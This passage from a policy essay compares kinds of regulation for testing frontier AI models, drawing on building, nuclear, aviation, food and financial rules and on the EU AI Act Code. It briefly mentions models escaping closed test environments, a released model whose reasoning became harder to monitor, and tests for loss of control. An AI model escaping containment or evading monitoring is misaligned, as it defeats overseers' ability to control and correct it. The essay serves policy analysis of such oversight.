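Builders soon covered many houses and apartment blocks with smooth panels or synthetic plaster that let water in. Problems appeared from the mid-1990s but did not become a national scandal until 2002. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, cite an estimated financial liability of NZ$11.3 billion. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* gives a range of up to NZ$33 billion, on the assumption that 110,000 homes would each cost NZ$300,000 to repair or replace.

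*Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, by the political scientist Peter May (2004), examines why the problem grew so large. Builders could get approval from the local council or from a private certifier, whose certificates the council had to accept. The act did not require inspections during construction. Neither councils nor certifiers could judge how the new materials would perform, and the national authority gave them little guidance. Developers could also choose where to build and who would certify the work, which led to a "race to the bottom". Illinois will give AI developers a similar freedom by letting them choose their own auditors.

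May does not think the outcome-based code itself caused the leaks. Similar materials failed under more prescriptive rules in Vancouver and parts of the United States. Vancouver suspended their use until Canada updated its requirements, whereas New Zealand let the problem continue for years. MBIE's *Weathertight homes*, a New Zealand government case study, also attributes the leaks to a combination of causes.

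May's explanation is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out the outcome-based approach as part of the cause. A code that lets builders try anything needs stronger checks than a list of approved materials does. New Zealand adopted its code partly to reduce the burden of regulation, so it was unlikely to pay for those checks. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* also points to weak feedback from local councils and unclear responsibility for investigating failures.

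The delay weakened the penalties too. By the time owners sought compensation, several large building firms in Auckland had gone into receivership, and many certifiers could no longer get insurance. New Zealand replaced the act in 2004 but kept a performance-based code.

### Harm that is rare or has never happened

New Zealand could count its leaking homes, but an AI catastrophe may be so rare that a regulator has no results to measure. Suppose developers release 100 similar models and none contributes to a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe per model could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that none of the 100 models would contribute to one (0.97^100). Showing in the same way that the chance was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 models, and by then results from the early models would be weak evidence about the latest ones.

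Regulators in other fields measure something that is more common than the disaster they want to prevent and could lead to it. American nuclear regulators track unplanned reactor shutdowns, unavailable safety systems and radioactive releases. Fire engineers use computer models to predict how a building would perform in a set of standard fires, although deaths also depend on how people behave. The government set enforceable limits on Salmonella in meat but not on E. coli, because it lacked comparable research on E. coli.

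Someone must also decide how much harm is acceptable. In a survey that May cites, only 20% of officials who help write building codes felt comfortable specifying an acceptable loss of life.

Escapes from a closed test environment are probably the best AI equivalent of unplanned reactor shutdowns. They have already happened, investigators can count them, and a company that can't contain a model in testing has an obvious safety problem. A model's score on a biology test is a much weaker substitute, because its link to real attacks is unproven.

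### Paying for a better test

Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of €70 billion can choose between two tests for dangerous models. Test A costs €3 million per model and misses 60% of the dangerous ones. Test B costs €5 million per model and misses 20%. One model in ten is dangerous, and the developer withholds any model the test flags. The law sets only an outcome, that no dangerous model may reach the market, and the fine for each violation is 3% of turnover, or €2.1 billion.

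With test A, 6% of all the developer's models are dangerous and reach the market (0.1 × 0.6). With test B, the figure is 2%. B therefore prevents a dangerous release for 4% of models, but its financial value depends on how often the regulator catches a miss:

| Share of misses the regulator catches and fines | Expected fines that B saves per model | Extra cost of B | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
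| 50% | 0.04 × 0.5 × €2.1 billion = €42 million | €2 million | Yes |
| 2% | 0.04 × 0.02 × €2.1 billion = €1.68 million | €2 million | No |

B pays for itself once the regulator catches about 2.4% of misses, if we ignore the cost to the developer when a test finds a dangerous model. B finds 8 dangerous models in every 100, compared with 4 for A. If each discovery costs the developer €500 million in delays and repairs, the additional discoveries cost €20 million per model tested, and the regulator would have to catch about 26% of misses before B was worth buying.

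Suppose instead that the law requires test A by name. A developer that runs A has complied even if the test misses a dangerous model, so also running B can't save it any money in fines. Running only B breaks the law, so a developer that wants to use B must pay for both tests, and it gets no legal benefit from the additional €5 million.

A rule that names test A still has the advantage of being easier to enforce than the outcome rule. If the regulator catches only 2% of misses, even A isn't worth buying under the outcome rule, because it costs €3 million and saves €1.68 million in fines. The developer might then run no test at all. An inspector can easily check whether a developer ran A, so a rule that names it could stop 40% of dangerous models. A mediocre compulsory test can therefore be better than an outcome rule that the regulator can hardly enforce.

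### Who decides what the state of the art is

A state-of-the-art clause is meant to reward developers for using test B without naming it. Once experts accept that B is better, a developer that still relies on A breaks the rule, even if nobody finds a dangerous model that A missed. The regulator only has to find out which test the developer ran. If the fine for using A were €50 million, a 4% chance of being fined would mean an expected fine of €2 million, which equals the extra cost of running B.

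Such clauses can demand more or less. In its Kalkar decision of 1978, about a nuclear reactor, Germany's Constitutional Court distinguished three standards:

- The generally recognised rules of technology are the methods that most practitioners already accept.
- The state of technology means the most advanced methods, even if most practitioners have not adopted them.
- The state of science and technology means whatever precautions the latest science considers necessary. If nobody can yet build them, the operator gets no licence.

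The Code's "best practice" resembles the generally recognised rules, and its "state of the art" is closest to the state of technology. Its ban on releasing a model with unacceptable risks is somewhat like the German standard for nuclear power, except that each signatory defines "acceptable" for itself.

The companies bound by the clause also strongly influence what counts as the state of the art, because they have the unreleased models, the versions without safeguards, the records of real use and most of the computing power. Stelling and colleagues compared the Code's third draft with what leading companies already did or promised voluntarily. Such a comparison is a good guide to best practice, but only a comparison with outside research will reveal when every company tests badly.

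Companies also help to interpret the Code. In a taskforce, signatories and the AI Office discuss how to carry out the Code's measures, and *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* describes these meetings as where the Commission fills in the detail. The Office needs to know what is feasible, but it should not rely only on companies that benefit from a lenient interpretation to tell it. During the drafting, some in industry objected that the proposed access for external evaluators went far beyond current norms. If current norms limit what the Code can require, companies can keep the requirement weak by giving outsiders little access.

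A developer that invents a better test may also hesitate to publish it, because going back to a cheaper test would then be hard. If the developer keeps the test secret, nobody can hold it to that method. It does have one reason to publish, which is that publication could oblige its rivals to pay for the test as well and so remove their cost advantage.

Even a regulator that sees every company's results may be unable to tell which method is best. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that companies' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The AI Office could rely less on the companies by taking advice from its contractors and independent scientists and publishing a yearly list of methods it no longer considers state of the art. A list of inadequate methods would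 be safer than a list of approved ones, because developers could still adopt anything better.

### Two ways to make companies' choices clearer

Martino Lena's proposal for a public taxonomy, which Tech Policy Press published in November 2026, would have the AI Office list the points in a model's life where developers have to make value judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. At each point, a developer would state what it decided and on what principles. The Office could then compare developers and question outliers.

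One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, which left it unclear whether it could have done it. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, choosing to risk overestimating the model's abilities rather than missing one. Martino Lena considers this defensible but points out that nothing in the system card distinguishes it from a technical choice. She also cites OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Better measurement could show how much harder it had become, but it could not determine how much loss of monitoring is acceptable.

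The taxonomy would require few resources, and the Office could start with public documents, as Martino Lena does. Its main weakness is that lawyers could fill in every entry with the same vague paragraph. Harrow, for example, could explain its 95% threshold as "a balanced judgement based on expert advice". The Office would still need staff who could ask which experts Harrow consulted and what they said.

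The European Commission was more prescriptive in its report of 28 October 2026 on Commitment 8, the part of the Code on responsibility for risk. The commitment distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. Companies must also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

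The report interprets the commitment from its wording, context and purpose, and from general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It turns the part on the four responsibilities into a detailed checklist, but for resources and culture it gives only priorities. This is sensible because banks and other industries have divided responsibility for risk in similar ways for years, so a checklist is less likely to lock companies into an immature method. It is also easy to check whether a company has named a risk owner, but not whether staff feel free to report bad news.

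A checklist can still encourage empty compliance, since Harrow could give four employees the right titles and leave its testing unchanged. The Office would learn more by asking when the person responsible for assurance last disagreed with the person who owned the risk, and what happened next.

### The cases by type of rule

Most of the AI instruments and older cases combine several types of rule, so the table gives the main ones.

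| Case | Type of rule | Method demanded | Power to verify | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | State-of-the-art and management-based | Evaluation, elicitation, risk modelling | AI Office can demand documents, test models and impose fines | New written policies; little evidence of new tests |
| NIST guidance on AI | Voluntary, management-based | Organisations choose their own tests | None | No clear case of an added test for dangerous abilities |
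| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Disclosure and management-based | Whatever the developer's framework promises | States can sue | Complaints in California; New York's law starts in 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure and management-based | Yearly outside audit | Auditor sees unredacted documents | None yet; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Rules for auditors | Auditors propose or justify methods | State approves or registers auditors | None yet |
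| White House accord | Voluntary, management-based | Internal controls and outside auditor | None in law | Too early to judge |
| Government testing agreements | Voluntary, no fixed method | Institutes choose the tests | Developer must grant access | Repairs of specific faults |
| US drug rules | Outcome, with a prescribed method of proof | Controlled trials | FDA approval before sale | Trials became routine; fewer new drugs |
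| Aircraft failure targets | Outcome-based | Calculated failure probabilities | FAA approval, with much checking delegated | Routine analysis, but it missed the 737 MAX fault |
| Aircraft software | Method-prescriptive | MC/DC test coverage | FAA approval | Wide use despite the cost |
| Car crash tests | Outcome in a fixed test | Dummy readings below set limits | Government tests and recalls | Safer cars, but designed around the dummy |
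| Password rules | Method-prescriptive | Mixed characters, regular changes | Often outside auditors | Lasted years after contrary evidence |
| Payment-card standard | Mostly method-prescriptive | More than 200 requirements | Audits or questionnaires | Unclear; certified companies suffered breaches |
| Bank capital rules | Method-prescriptive | Value at risk and a backtest | Bank supervisors | Lasted about 20 years despite known flaws |
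| SR 11-7 | Management-based | Independent challenge of models | Bank examiners | Banks hired validators; better models unproven |
| Food safety (HACCP) | Management-based, with some limits | Hazard analysis, company's own controls | Inspectors and Salmonella samples | Less Salmonella |
| Chemical accidents | Management-based | Hazard analysis, written procedures | Inspections | Fewer damage claims, perhaps partly for other reasons |
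| Massachusetts toxics law | Management-based, planning only | Plans to use fewer toxic chemicals | Authorised planners certify plans | Use fell 41% in 1990–1999; other causes possible |
| New Zealand building code | Outcome-based | None named | Councils and private certifiers | Thousands of leaky buildings |
| Restaurant grades | Disclosure | Published inspection grade | County inspectors | Higher scores; health benefit doubtful |
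| Toxics Release Inventory | Disclosure | Published figures on releases | Factories report their own figures | Reported releases fell 45%, partly only on paper |

Rules that prescribe a method reliably spread that method, whether it is good or bad. They can also demand too much of some companies and too little of others, and they give companies little reason to look for a better method. Disclosure changes behaviour only if readers react in ways that matter to the company. Management-based rules had their best results in food safety, where inspectors could also test the product.

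### Matching the rule to the method

A management-based rule is the best choice when researchers still disagree about what to measure, as they do with tests for loss of control. Under such a rule, developers would have to plan their tests in advance, report how they ran them, and let outsiders try other methods.

A state-of-the-art clause suits methods that clearly work but are still improving, such as elicitation. Such a clause needs a regulator that regularly publishes its own view of which methods are out of date. The EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content is similarly flexible about some immature methods. According to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*, the drafters made forensic detection optional because it was not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. Signatories can also use a different marking technique if they prove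 it works equally well.

Lawmakers can prescribe a method once its results are repeatable and there is good evidence that it reduces harm. Multi-factor authentication is a reasonable example. Even then, the rule should have a review date and allow better alternatives. An outcome-based rule is preferable when a regulator can measure the result soon and cheaply, such as whether an AI agent escaped a test environment that was supposed to be closed.

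The most serious objection to this scheme is that it gives companies the most freedom where a mistake could do the most harm. Tests for loss of control are among the least mature, and a developer could keep claiming they are too immature for any firm requirement. Coglianese and Lazer similarly acknowledge that where regulators can't prescribe methods or measure results, they may also struggle to recognise good management.

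Lawmakers could answer part of this objection by requiring developers to apply the safeguards for a dangerous ability unless they can show that their model lacks it, as Anthropic already does for some biological and chemical risks. Developers would then have a reason to pay for better tests. Such a rule would unnecessarily restrict some harmless models, and it would work less well for loss of control, because nobody yet knows which safeguards would be enough.
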